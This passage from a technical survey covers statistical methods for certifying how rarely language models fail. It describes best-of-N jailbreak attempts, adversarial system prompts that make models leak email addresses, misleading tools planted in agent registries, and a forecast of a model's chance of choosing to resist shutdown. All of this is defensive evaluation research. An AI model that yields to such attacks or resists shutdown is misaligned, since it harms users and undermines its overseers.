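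$$G(x)=\exp\!\big[-(1+\gamma x)^{-1/\gamma}\big],\qquad 1+\gamma x>0,$$

which becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$ when $\gamma=0$. The sign of $\gamma$ separates three families. The table describes them for losses.

| Family | $\gamma$ | How large losses thin out | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Negative | They stop at a fixed point | Finite |
| Gumbel | Zero | Roughly exponentially | Finite or unlimited |
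| Fréchet | Positive | As a power of the loss | Unlimited |

In a companion theorem, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold also approach a single family of curves, with the same $\gamma$. The team can therefore fit a curve to all its worst results, not just the maximum.

A score between 0 and 1 rules out the Fréchet family, because the loss can't exceed 1. In the Weibull family, the fitted curve has an end point, which estimates the true minimum score. For scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, $\gamma$ is −1 and a good fit puts the end point near 0.5.

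The fit can be misleading when scores have a hard floor. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 also scores zero because the model refuses. A sample of 100 phrasings misses all the refusals about 90% of the time, and the fit then still puts the end point near 0.5. In very large samples, the lowest score is almost always exactly zero, so no rescaling gives it a distribution from one of the three families. It is safer to bound the share of zeros by counting them and to fit a curve only to the other scores.

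### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid the hard floor by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. If a message leads the summarising tool to invent a figure in three of every 1,000 summaries, its elicitation probability for invented figures is 0.003. A single answer to that message would probably look fine, but the elicitation probability still measures the risk of failure.

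The forecast has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ evaluation queries, by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability of writing a specific text.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the *survival* $S$ of each, meaning the share of all queries that score higher. For the $i$-th highest, the estimate is $i/(m+1)$.
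4. Fit a straight line, $\log S=a\psi+b$, through these ten points.
5. For $n$ queries at deployment, find where the line reaches $S=1/n$, which is at $\psi=-(\log n+b)/a$, and convert back with $p=\exp(-e^{-\psi})$.

Jones and colleagues don't give the formula in step 3. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred it from Jones and colleagues' published plot.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it falls to 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and to about 3.4 for one in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

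The conversion in step 2 fails for a query whose sampled answers never show the behaviour, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per query and raised this to 500 when fewer than ten queries had shown the behaviour.

They justify the straight line by the Gumbel family, whose log survival function becomes nearly straight in the tail. They expect that family by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They regard taking the worst of more and more queries as a weak kind of optimisation that might follow a similar pattern.

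But a tail in the Gumbel family can be curved. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution's log survival function is curved, even though its maxima also approach the Gumbel form. One draw in 100 from a standard normal distribution exceeds 2.33, and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. Extending a straight line through these two points on a log-survival plot predicts that one in 100,000 exceeds 4.62, while the true value is 4.26. The theorem doesn't determine whether to extrapolate with a line or a normal curve, so the choice depends on how well each one forecasts.

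### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. Jones and colleagues divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set, measured as the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and their two base models.

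The alternative forecast fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores $\psi$, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to $-\log p$. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50 and 2.4 a factor of about 250. The second and third rows are averages of the published errors over all deployment sizes.

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
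| Mean absolute log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| With 100 evaluation queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| With 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Forecasts below the actual value | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within one order of magnitude of the actual value 72% of the time. If the mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell in advance which group a new forecast belongs to.

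Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the Gumbel-tail method made fewer of them. A bias that Schwarzer and Niekum found in step 3 may partly explain this. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on the logarithmic scale used for the line, its rarity averages about one in 1,800. The lower points have smaller errors, so the line tends to be too steep and its forecasts too high. The size of this bias depends on the tail, so it isn't a dependable safety margin.

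Jones and colleagues also forecast *aggregate risk*, the chance that a model shows the behaviour at least once when it answers each of $n$ queries once. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail method had a mean error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

### The beta model of repeated attempts

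In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a set of harmful requests fixed and increase the number of attempts at each one. Each attempt uses a newly sampled prompt and answer, and it counts as a failure if a judge model classifies the answer as harmful. They forecast the share of requests with at least one failure after $N$ attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the share of requests with no failures is the average of the per-request minimum scores, the kind of average that kept falling in the table from Cao and colleagues.

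A request that fails with probability $\theta$ on each attempt gets through $N$ independent attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Feng and colleagues assume that $\theta$ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, with density $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}/B(\alpha,\beta)$, where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability 1. Multiplying this density by $(1-\theta)^N$ only raises the power of $1-\theta$ from $\beta-1$ to $N+\beta-1$. The product has the shape of another beta density, so the average over requests is the ratio of the two constants:

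$$E\big[(1-\theta)^N\big]=\frac{B(\alpha,N+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx N^{-\alpha}\,\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $N$. If $\theta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and the exact share of requests without a failure is $1/(N+1)$.

How fast the share declines depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, ten times as many attempts reduce the share without a failure to about a tenth, while with $\alpha=0.3$ they only halve it. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a failure probability close to zero. Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows quickly when $\alpha$ is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

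To forecast the share of requests with no failure after $N$ attempts, they run $n$ attempts on every request and choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed failure counts most likely. Their preferred version then multiplies the share with no failure after $n$ attempts by $(n/N)^\alpha$. If 40% of requests have no failure after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 20%.

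They tested this on 159 requests, with 12 combinations of prompt-writing method, model and judge. The forecast used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests with at least one failure after 1,000 attempts, and its mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its table of results supports 1.66.) A simpler forecast that used each request's observed failure rate had an error of 12.04 points, partly because it assumed that a request with no failures in 100 attempts would never fail.

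This is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but in half of the combinations more than 97% of requests had failed by 1,000 attempts, so those forecasts could not have been much too high. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and the largest error was 6.05 points. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine combinations.

The basic model also implies that every request eventually fails. Feng and colleagues extend it so that a share $\pi$ of requests never fails, and the share that has failed at least once levels off at $1-\pi$. But 100 attempts are hardly enough to distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in 100,000 attempts, since the second kind would get through all 100 without failing 99.9% of the time. The two possibilities give similar forecasts for 1,000 attempts but very different ones for a million.

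### A cluster that the sample missed

Suppose the population in the Gumbel-tail example also contains a separate cluster that makes up one in 10,000 queries, each with an elicitation probability of 0.9. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries would miss the cluster 90% of the time, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would then still be about 1 in 2,400. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten from the cluster, so its worst query would have an elicitation probability of at least 0.9, more than 2,000 times the forecast.

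A better curve wouldn't help, because a sample that misses the cluster looks exactly like a sample from a population without one, as in the proof that no distribution-free method bounds the true minimum. Any curve, goodness-of-fit test or confidence interval gives the same result in both cases. The counting bound remains valid. Under that bound, at most 0.3% of queries have a higher elicitation probability than any in the sample, and a cluster of 0.01% is within that limit.

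Schwarzer and Niekum include this effect in their breakdown of the forecast error, taken as the forecast minus the highest deployment score:

$$\text{error}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}.$$

$T$ is the noise from random variation in which queries were sampled, and $C$ is the error from a curved tail. $G$ is the amount by which a cluster missing from the sample raises the highest deployment score, so it always biases the forecast downward.

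They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection. The behaviour was beginning the answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the worst of a deployment set of 2,050, only about eight times as many. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. These errors may come from a curved tail as well as from missing clusters.

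Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. They built a test population in which 0.32% of prompts were of a rare, high-risk kind. Samples of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while deployment sets of 891 usually contained at least one. Retraining reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while correcting the forecasts without changing the model reduced it by a factor of less than 6. But the training data included the rare kind of prompt, so this doesn't show that retraining would help with a kind nobody knows about.

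### How far the successful forecasts reach

Held-out forecasts have worked for several kinds of behaviour, which is evidence that damaging clusters aren't everywhere. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned answer to two-option questions, for example about resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts for the worst prompt had a mean absolute log error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. We should expect smaller log errors here, because the probability of choosing one of two answers is much larger than that of producing a specific sentence. The two methods did about equally well on averages over groups of ten questions.

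In another test, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking for a keyword. Their forecasts had a log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value in the evaluation set as the forecast.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the rewrites more effective at eliciting harmful answers. They then estimated each version's probability of getting a harmful answer. Rewording alone could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion for the original to 0.15% for the worst rewrite.

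Angell and colleagues then used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites as an evaluation set to predict how likely the worst of the remaining rewrites was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were close. But each request had 25 rewrites, so the evaluation set almost certainly included at least one version of every request. The test therefore covers only new wordings of those requests. The remaining set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

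The tests by Jones and colleagues extrapolate further, but still by at most three orders of magnitude. Even a deployment set of 90,000 queries has a 5% chance of missing a cluster that makes up one in 30,000 queries, and it will usually miss much rarer ones. A forecast can then look accurate because neither the sample nor the deployment set contains the cluster. Jones and colleagues suggest that deployments of billions would need only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tested.

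Their evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same generator, and they did not study what happens when the two sets of queries differ in kind. For each dangerous question, a single set of instructions produced all 100,000 queries, which are probably more alike than real users' messages. This similarity may help explain why their forecasts were usually too high while the forecasts for the WildChat prompts were too low, although the models and behaviours also differed.

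A team can reduce its reliance on an assumed shape by sampling rare cases more often than they occur in use and correcting for the difference, which is called *importance sampling*. If technical messages are ten times as common in the test as in use, each one counts for a tenth as much. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents methods for finding a model's rare outputs and estimating their probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does the same for rare behaviour that particular prompts cause, and requires an explicit probability distribution over prompts. Such methods can measure a cluster far too rare for ordinary sampling if the search reaches it. They also produce many of the failures under study, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this can be dangerous when the failures are severe.

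## How a population of prompts is declared

A bound on a failure rate or a quantile applies to one prompt population, so a team reporting a bound has to say which prompts are in the population and how likely each one is. If the team wants to cover every wording of a summarising instruction, "all paraphrases of this request" is not a sufficient description, because it doesn't settle which wordings count as paraphrases or how often each one occurs.

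### What "all paraphrases" leaves open

Researchers decide which wordings count as equivalent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, treats two judging prompts as semantically equivalent although only one of them includes step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. A researcher who thinks step-by-step instructions change the task would leave one prompt out of the population, and the disagreements would no longer count as sensitivity to wording.

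The frequencies of the wordings matter even if everyone agrees on the wordings themselves. Suppose two paraphrasing models both produce the earlier population of 100 phrasings, of which 80 score 0.90, 14 score 0.60, five score 0.40 and one scores 0.10. If the first model produces them all equally often, 6% of its output scores 0.40 or lower, and its 5% quantile is 0.40. The second produces plain wordings more often, and each of the 20 weaker phrasings half as often as the first model does. Then 3% of its output scores 0.40 or lower, so its 5% quantile is 0.60.

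With 1,000 draws, the 39th-lowest score is a 95% lower confidence bound on the 5% quantile. That score would usually be 0.40 for one paraphrasing model and 0.60 for the other, and each bound would be correct for its own model. The true minimum is 0.10 for both models because it depends only on which phrasings can occur.

### A finite list

The simplest way to declare a population is to list it. If the team writes down 500 templates and gives them equal weight, it can find the true minimum by testing them all. The earlier impossibility proof doesn't apply, because it relies on failures that make up an arbitrarily small share of the population, and each template here makes up 0.2%.

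If the team can afford only 100 tests, it can draw 100 templates at random without replacement. Each template has the same chance of being in the sample, so the worst one is included with probability 100/500, or 20%. For a list of $N$ templates and a sample of $n$, the probability of missing all of the $j$ worst is

$$\binom{N-j}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

In this example, the probability is 5.3% for $j=13$ and 4.2% for $j=14$, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 500 templates score below the sample minimum.

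| Templates tested, out of 500 | Chance of including the worst | Most that can score below the sample minimum, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 27 |
| 100 | 20% | 13 |
| 250 | 50% | 4 |
| 400 | 80% | 1 |
| 475 | 95% | 0 |

A small sample is enough to bound, at a given confidence level, how many templates are worse than the worst one tested, but finding the worst template overall requires testing almost all of them. If the team can test 475 of the 500 templates, it might as well test the remaining 25, because the result would then be certain and need no confidence level.

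### Grammars, paraphrasing models and logs

A *grammar* describes a long list by giving rules for building its entries. In 2023, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* introduced FormatSpread, an early tool that used a grammar of prompt formats. The grammar varied features such as separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering. FormatSpread sampled formats from it, then concentrated its testing on those that looked best or worst. The results cover prompt layout but not rewordings of the instruction.

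The rules of a grammar need probabilities too. Suppose a grammar leaves the items in a prompt unnumbered half the time and otherwise uses one of four numbering styles. If the team instead gave all five formats equal probability, only a fifth of the prompts would have unnumbered items. A tool that fails whenever the items are unnumbered, and only then, would have a failure rate of 50% in the first population and 20% in the second.

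With a paraphrasing model, the team usually can't list the population, but it can sample from it. If the team also uses a filter to remove rewordings that change the meaning, the population is what the filter lets through. Let $g(w)$ be the probability that the model produces wording $w$, and $a(w)$ the probability that the filter accepts it. The population then gives $w$ the probability

$$q(w)=\frac{g(w)\,a(w)}{\sum_v g(v)\,a(v)}.$$

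Suppose 10% of the rewordings are odd, and the tool fails on half of those and none of the others. The failure rate is 5%. If the filter accepts 98% of ordinary rewordings but only 40% of odd ones, whether or not the tool fails on them, the failure rate among accepted rewordings is 2.2%, with no change to the tool. The team can check a sample of the rejected rewordings by hand to find out whether they kept their meaning, in which case the filter removed real failures, or changed it, in which case the filter removed faulty tests.

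Accepted rewordings remain independent draws if the filter judges each one separately, but not if it compares each one with those already accepted, for example to make the set more varied.

The team can also sample from a log of real messages. A random sample from last month's log supports a bound on last month's messages, even if many came from the same customer, because the bound relies on the randomness of the team's selection. The bound may not hold for next month's messages if they differ from last month's.

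A team that uses a log as its population must still choose how to weight the messages. Suppose one of 100 customers sends 40% of the messages, and the tool fails on half of that customer's messages but on only 1% of everyone else's. If the team draws messages at random, the failure rate is 20.6%, which describes the tool's overall workload. If it draws a customer at random and then one of that customer's messages, the failure rate is 1.5%, which describes the average customer's experience.

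Logs are less useful for studying different phrasings of one request, because few customers make exactly the same request. The team would have to decide which messages mean the same thing, which brings back the problem of equivalence.

### Every prompt within a few edits

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee for every prompt that differs from a given one in at most $d$ tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and it requires no probabilities for these prompts. Even when $d$ is 2, the guarantee covers about 480 billion variants of a 20-token prompt if the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

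Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply the method to safety detectors, which are language models with instructions to flag harmful requests. One version works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the request, and mask each token in each copy with probability $\beta$.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Treat the request as harmful if the share of flagged copies is at least a threshold $\tau$.

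Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. The random masking hides all $d$ of them in a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, and the attacker has no influence on what the detector does with those copies. Let $p_A$ be the share of copies that the detector would flag for the original request. At most $1-\beta^d$ of this share can come from copies in which some replaced token stays visible. The share flagged after the attack, $p_{\text{adv}}$, therefore satisfies

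$$p_{\text{adv}}\;\ge\;p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, masking hides two replaced tokens in 1% of the copies. If the detector flags 99.9% of the original's copies, it must flag at least 0.9% of the copies after any attack that replaces two tokens.

This guarantee is useful only if the threshold is very low. Chen and colleagues set it at 46 flagged copies per million. In a subset of their tests, raising it to 10% reduced the average number of covered replacements to zero. They chose the low threshold using a set of harmless prompts but don't present this as an independent estimate of how often the detector would flag harmless requests in general.

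The method also takes a lot of computation. To bound $p_A$, Chen and colleagues used 1,000,000 noisy copies of each of 50 harmful requests, or 50 million for each detector and type of noise. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.00 token replacements with masking and 2.02 with random token substitution. Each request's guarantee holds with 99% confidence, without correction for testing 50 requests.

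The guarantee covers the smoothed detector, not GPT-4o by itself, and each new request needs its own calculation. It also doesn't cover paraphrases in general, because a paraphrase can replace nearly every token and keep the meaning. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that changing about three tokens, on average, would be enough to make the harmful requests harmless, so a guarantee for many more replacements would require the detector to flag harmless requests.

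For the summarising tool, the same formula can give a lower bound on the average score over noisy copies of the instruction, but the bound is too low to be useful. With $\beta=0.1$ and two replaced tokens, it is at most 0.01, even if every noisy copy of the original instruction scores 1. Masking half of the tokens would raise this maximum to 0.25, but the tool would then receive only half of the instruction.

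### Programs that define the population

In Lumos, the language from Chaudhary and colleagues, the program that samples the prompts also defines the population. The programmer represents possible scenarios as a *graph*, a set of points with links between them, and assigns relative weights for sampling parts of it. In one example, each point is a harmful question and each link joins two questions with related meanings. Each draw is a whole conversation, whose questions come from a random path through the graph with no repeats. The model fails if any of its answers is harmful.

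The same approach works for images. Chaudhary and colleagues defined a population of driving scenes with right turns in the rain and found, with high confidence, that the model Qwen-VL responds safely in at most 10% of cases. They also certified with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information over a population of adversarial prompts.

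*BEAVER* combines a per-prompt calculation with sampling over prompts. For each prompt, a program explores the model's possible answers, starting with the most probable, and adds up the probabilities of those that break a rule. Suppose it finds rule-breaking answers with a total probability of 12% and acceptable answers with a total of 60%, leaving 28% unexplored. The chance of a violation is then between 12% and 40%. The program classifies a prompt as risky once it has shown this chance is above 10%. This step needs no confidence level, because the program reads the probabilities directly from the model. That requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

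In the privacy test, a prompt pairs one of 50 requests for an email address with an adversarial system prompt, and every pair is equally likely. For each of the five models, the certificate is a lower bound of at least 42% on the share of prompts that are risky. Since a risky prompt may leak an address only slightly more than 10% of the time, the certificate guarantees only that the overall leak probability is at least 4.2%.

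This population may also be small enough to test in full. With 100 to 200 system prompts for each request, it has 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. The program checked 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, so at that speed a full test would take at most about 14 hours. Testing every pair would give exact counts instead of confidence bounds, although some prompts would remain undecided.

Undecided prompts matter more when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. In a test of toxic language, the program classified 54 of 300 prompts as risky for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided. Counting only the 54 gives a lower bound of 14% on the share of risky prompts. For an upper bound, the undecided prompts must be counted as risky too, which gives about 58%.

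*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) studies *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out tasks using software tools such as calendars and email. An agent often picks a tool from a public registry by reading descriptions that outsiders have written. In each trial, a generator adds five misleading tools to the registry, and the agent picks a tool for a user's request. The generator then replaces the five with new ones based on the agent's choice. A trial lasts ten rounds and succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round.

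The rounds within a trial depend on one another, but each trial starts from scratch, so the 1,000 outcomes are independent and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. The table shows results for an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, alongside two tests from *BEAVER*.

| Certificate | One draw | Draws | Bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BEAVER*, privacy | Request for an email address with an adversarial system prompt | 300 | At least 42% of prompts risky, for each model |
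| *BEAVER*, insecure code | Unfinished C or C++ code with an adversarial system prompt | 300 | At least 27% of prompts risky, for each model |
| Yeon and colleagues, tools that look authoritative but don't do the job | User request with ten rounds of added tools | 1,000 | At most 20% of trials succeed |
| Yeon and colleagues, tools for a related but different task | User request with ten rounds of added tools | 1,000 | At most 75% of trials succeed |

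Yeon and colleagues also show how much a certificate can depend on the generator. For the authoritative-looking tools, they tried two other generators that made the same number of queries but didn't use the agent's earlier choices. The upper bound on success rose from 20% to 37% with one and 43% with the other. Each bound is valid for its own generator, but a stronger generator could push the success rate lower still, so Yeon and colleagues limit their claim to the class of generators they define. The bound also depends on the number of rounds. With the original generator, it was 50% after one round.

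### A fixed bank or a random sample

To compare several models, a team can test them all on a fixed bank of prompts or draw a fresh random sample for each. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how rewording affects models that judge answers, argues for a fixed bank because other researchers can reuse results from a fixed set of paraphrases. An evaluation over a prompt distribution chosen for one study, it argues, has to be repeated for every new judge.

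Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measure how much a judge's verdict probabilities vary between $K$ prompts under each option. If the $K$ prompts are the whole population, the variance has $K$ in the denominator. If they are independent draws from a generator, an unbiased estimate of the generator's variance has $K-1$ instead. The second figure is 20% higher than the first for six prompts and 2% higher for 48.

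Whether the 48 prompts are a fixed bank or a sample from a generator affects the uncertainty far more than the estimate. With a fixed bank, the only randomness is in the judge's answers, so the team can make the result as precise as it likes by repeating the calls. If a generator produced the prompts, the zero-failure bound implies that up to about 6% of the generator's prompts could be worse than the worst of the 48, and repeating the calls wouldn't change that bound.

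Feng and colleagues give finite-sample guarantees for fixed banks of prompts and leave generated prompts to future work. They also tested whether one finding held beyond their original bank. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0, which makes a model's answers less random, made Qwen3.6-27B more consistent when it judged the same prompt repeatedly, but its variation between prompts rose nearly fivefold. Variation between prompts also rose in further tests, which included 24 new prompts. This is evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to the original 48 prompts, but it doesn't bound the judge's behaviour on other wordings.

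A fixed bank also becomes less useful if developers tune their models to it. A team can get some of the benefits of both options by drawing the bank at random from a declared generator and keeping it private. All the models are then tested on the same prompts, and each model built without access to the bank gets a valid bound for the generator's whole output. If the team wants the bounds for several models to hold together, it should divide δ among the models.

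A team can decide what the bank or generator should include by using *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour. The investigator first declares a *universe of admissible observations*, meaning all the measurement conditions they would accept as substitutes for one another. An exam board, for example, might accept any trained marker and any question on the syllabus. For prompts, the team would state which differences in wording it considers irrelevant to the result, such as word order or politeness, and which would change the task.

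In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) applied the theory to language models. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, using several prompting strategies, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. They then divided the variation in the squared error among the lessons, the aspects of teaching, the models and the prompting strategies. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of that variation.

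A team can use this kind of analysis to judge whether a larger sample of prompts is worthwhile. But the analysis treats the effects of prompting strategies as random draws from a normal distribution, and it estimates their variance rather than their worst values. It therefore gives no distribution-free bound on the low end of performance.

### What to publish with a certificate

Someone who wants to check a certificate must be able to draw prompts from the same population and repeat the test. The table lists what the team should publish and why.

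| Information | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Generator, with its version, instructions and settings | To draw more prompts from the same population |
| Weights on prompts, customers or grammar rules | To reproduce how often each prompt occurs |
| Filter, and the share of prompts it rejected | To see which wordings the claim leaves out |
| Random seeds and the sampled prompts | To confirm which prompts the team drew |
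| Version and decoding settings of the tested model | To run the same system |
| Grader and its version | To score answers in the same way |
| Threshold, and when the team chose it | To rule out a threshold picked to suit the results |
| Sample size $n$, sampling method and stopping rule | To choose the right formula |
| Number of failures and δ | To recalculate the bound |

A certificate for the summarising tool might read: "We drew 299 rewordings of our instruction independently from the attached generator and filter, using a seed we published in advance. We ran version 3.1 of the tool at temperature 0 with each rewording on the same 200 messages, and the attached grader scored the summaries. No rewording had an average score below 0.5, a threshold we set before testing. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the rewordings from this generator and filter average below 0.5 on these messages."

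The team has to publish the seed before testing, because otherwise it could try several seeds and report the best result. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of prompts, and the team tries 20 seeds with 59 draws each. The team has a 63% chance of getting at least one sample with no failures, which would appear to certify a failure rate below 5%.

Decoding settings need to be declared with the same care. The certificates from *BEAVER* hold only for sampling at temperature 1 and for answers up to a fixed length. Feng and colleagues found that temperature alone can change how much a judge's verdicts depend on wording.

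Publishing the generator's version may not be enough if another company hosts the generator. If that company withdraws the model, the 299 rewordings remain available as a fixed bank, but nobody can draw more from the same population.

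## When users' prompts differ from the sampled ones

A certificate for the summarising tool covers the rewordings that one generator and filter produce. In their own messages, customers leave out words, mistype others, and often favour wordings the generator rarely produces. The certificate still bounds the tool's failure rate on these messages if the team can bound how much their distribution differs from that of the generated rewordings.

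### Ratios and distances between populations

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces prompt $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that a user does. Suppose users produce every prompt at most $B$ times as often as the generator, so $q(x)\le B\,p(x)$. Adding up both sides over the prompts on which the tool fails gives

$$\sum_{x\text{ fails}} q(x)\;\le\;B\sum_{x\text{ fails}} p(x).$$

If the generator's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, the users' rate is therefore at most $B\varepsilon$. With $B=4$, a 5% bound for the generator becomes a 20% bound for users. To certify 5% for users, the team would have to show that the generator's rate is at most 1.25%, which takes 239 draws without a failure instead of 59.

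The same rule applies to tail means. With $B=4$, the average loss over the worst 5% of users' prompts is at most the average over the worst 1.25% of the generator's prompts.

Another measure of the mismatch is the *total variation distance*, $d$, which is the largest difference between a set of prompts' probabilities under the two populations, over all possible sets. The failing prompts are one such set, so the users' failure rate is at most $\varepsilon+d$.

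| Generator's failure rate | Users' rate if $B=4$ | Users' rate if $d=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | at most 20% | at most 10% |
| 1% | at most 4% | at most 6% |
| 0.1% | at most 0.4% | at most 5.1% |

For rare failures, adding $d$ makes the certified bound much looser unless $d$ is tiny. But $d$ can be useful when users write prompts that the generator never produces. Suppose 3% of users' messages mix two languages, the generator writes only in one, and the other 97% have the same distribution as its output. Then no finite $B$ exists, but $d$ is 0.03. The bound rises by three percentage points, which allows for a failure on every mixed-language message.

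The distance $d$ also limits how much a guarantee for the next prompt can weaken. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) prove that coverage changes by at most $d$, so a 95% guarantee becomes $95\%-d$. They add that estimating $d$ from samples alone is impractical. They instead bound the lost coverage using unlabelled prompts from the new population, but their main bound is on the average loss over all possible coverage targets. That average can be small even if the loss at the 95% target is large.

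A failure rate depends only on the scores, so $d$ can be far too pessimistic. Users and the generator might never word a prompt the same way, which makes $d$ equal to 1, but their prompts could still have the same distribution of scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) therefore bounds lost coverage by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative score curves. To measure that gap, the team needs scores for users' prompts, which it could use to bound the users' failure rate directly.

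### How generated prompts differ from real ones

A team can't establish $B$ from a sample, because $B$ is a maximum over every prompt. If one user in 1,000 types a wording that the generator produces once in a million draws, $B$ is at least 1,000, but a team that draws 1,000 rewordings will almost certainly miss it.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real users in WildChat conversations with 24 language models that imitate users. Each simulator received the goal of a real conversation and wrote the user's side of a new one. Another model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and the researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters. They calculated a divergence that rises when simulators miss behaviour that real users show.

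On coding tasks, this divergence was 0.025 between two groups of real users and 0.260 for the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On writing tasks, the figures were 0.016 and 0.482, excluding a simulator trained on WildChat itself. Simulators were closer to real users in what they requested than in communication style, which includes tone, length and formatting. Generated prompts may therefore be poorly suited to studying wording.

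These figures don't give a value of $B$, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between real and simulated frequencies, while $B$ is the largest ratio. Mehri and colleagues also add a small amount to every cluster's count, because otherwise a single behaviour that the simulator never showed would make the divergence infinite.

Generators also produce wordings that users wouldn't. *Say It Another Way* (2025) gives an example in which a synonym generator changed "stayed behind" to "lingered behind" and used "pacify" for calming someone down. One of two annotators rejected the result as unrealistic. If 30% of a generator's output is wording that no user would type, users' prompts must all come from the other 70%, so $B$ is at least 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

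Wordings missing from the sample are more dangerous, because they may be the ones on which the tool does worst. A paraphraser that writes clean sentences, for example, almost never makes typing errors, which probably lower accuracy more than paraphrases do, judging by the results of Romanou and colleagues.

### Correcting the sample with importance weights

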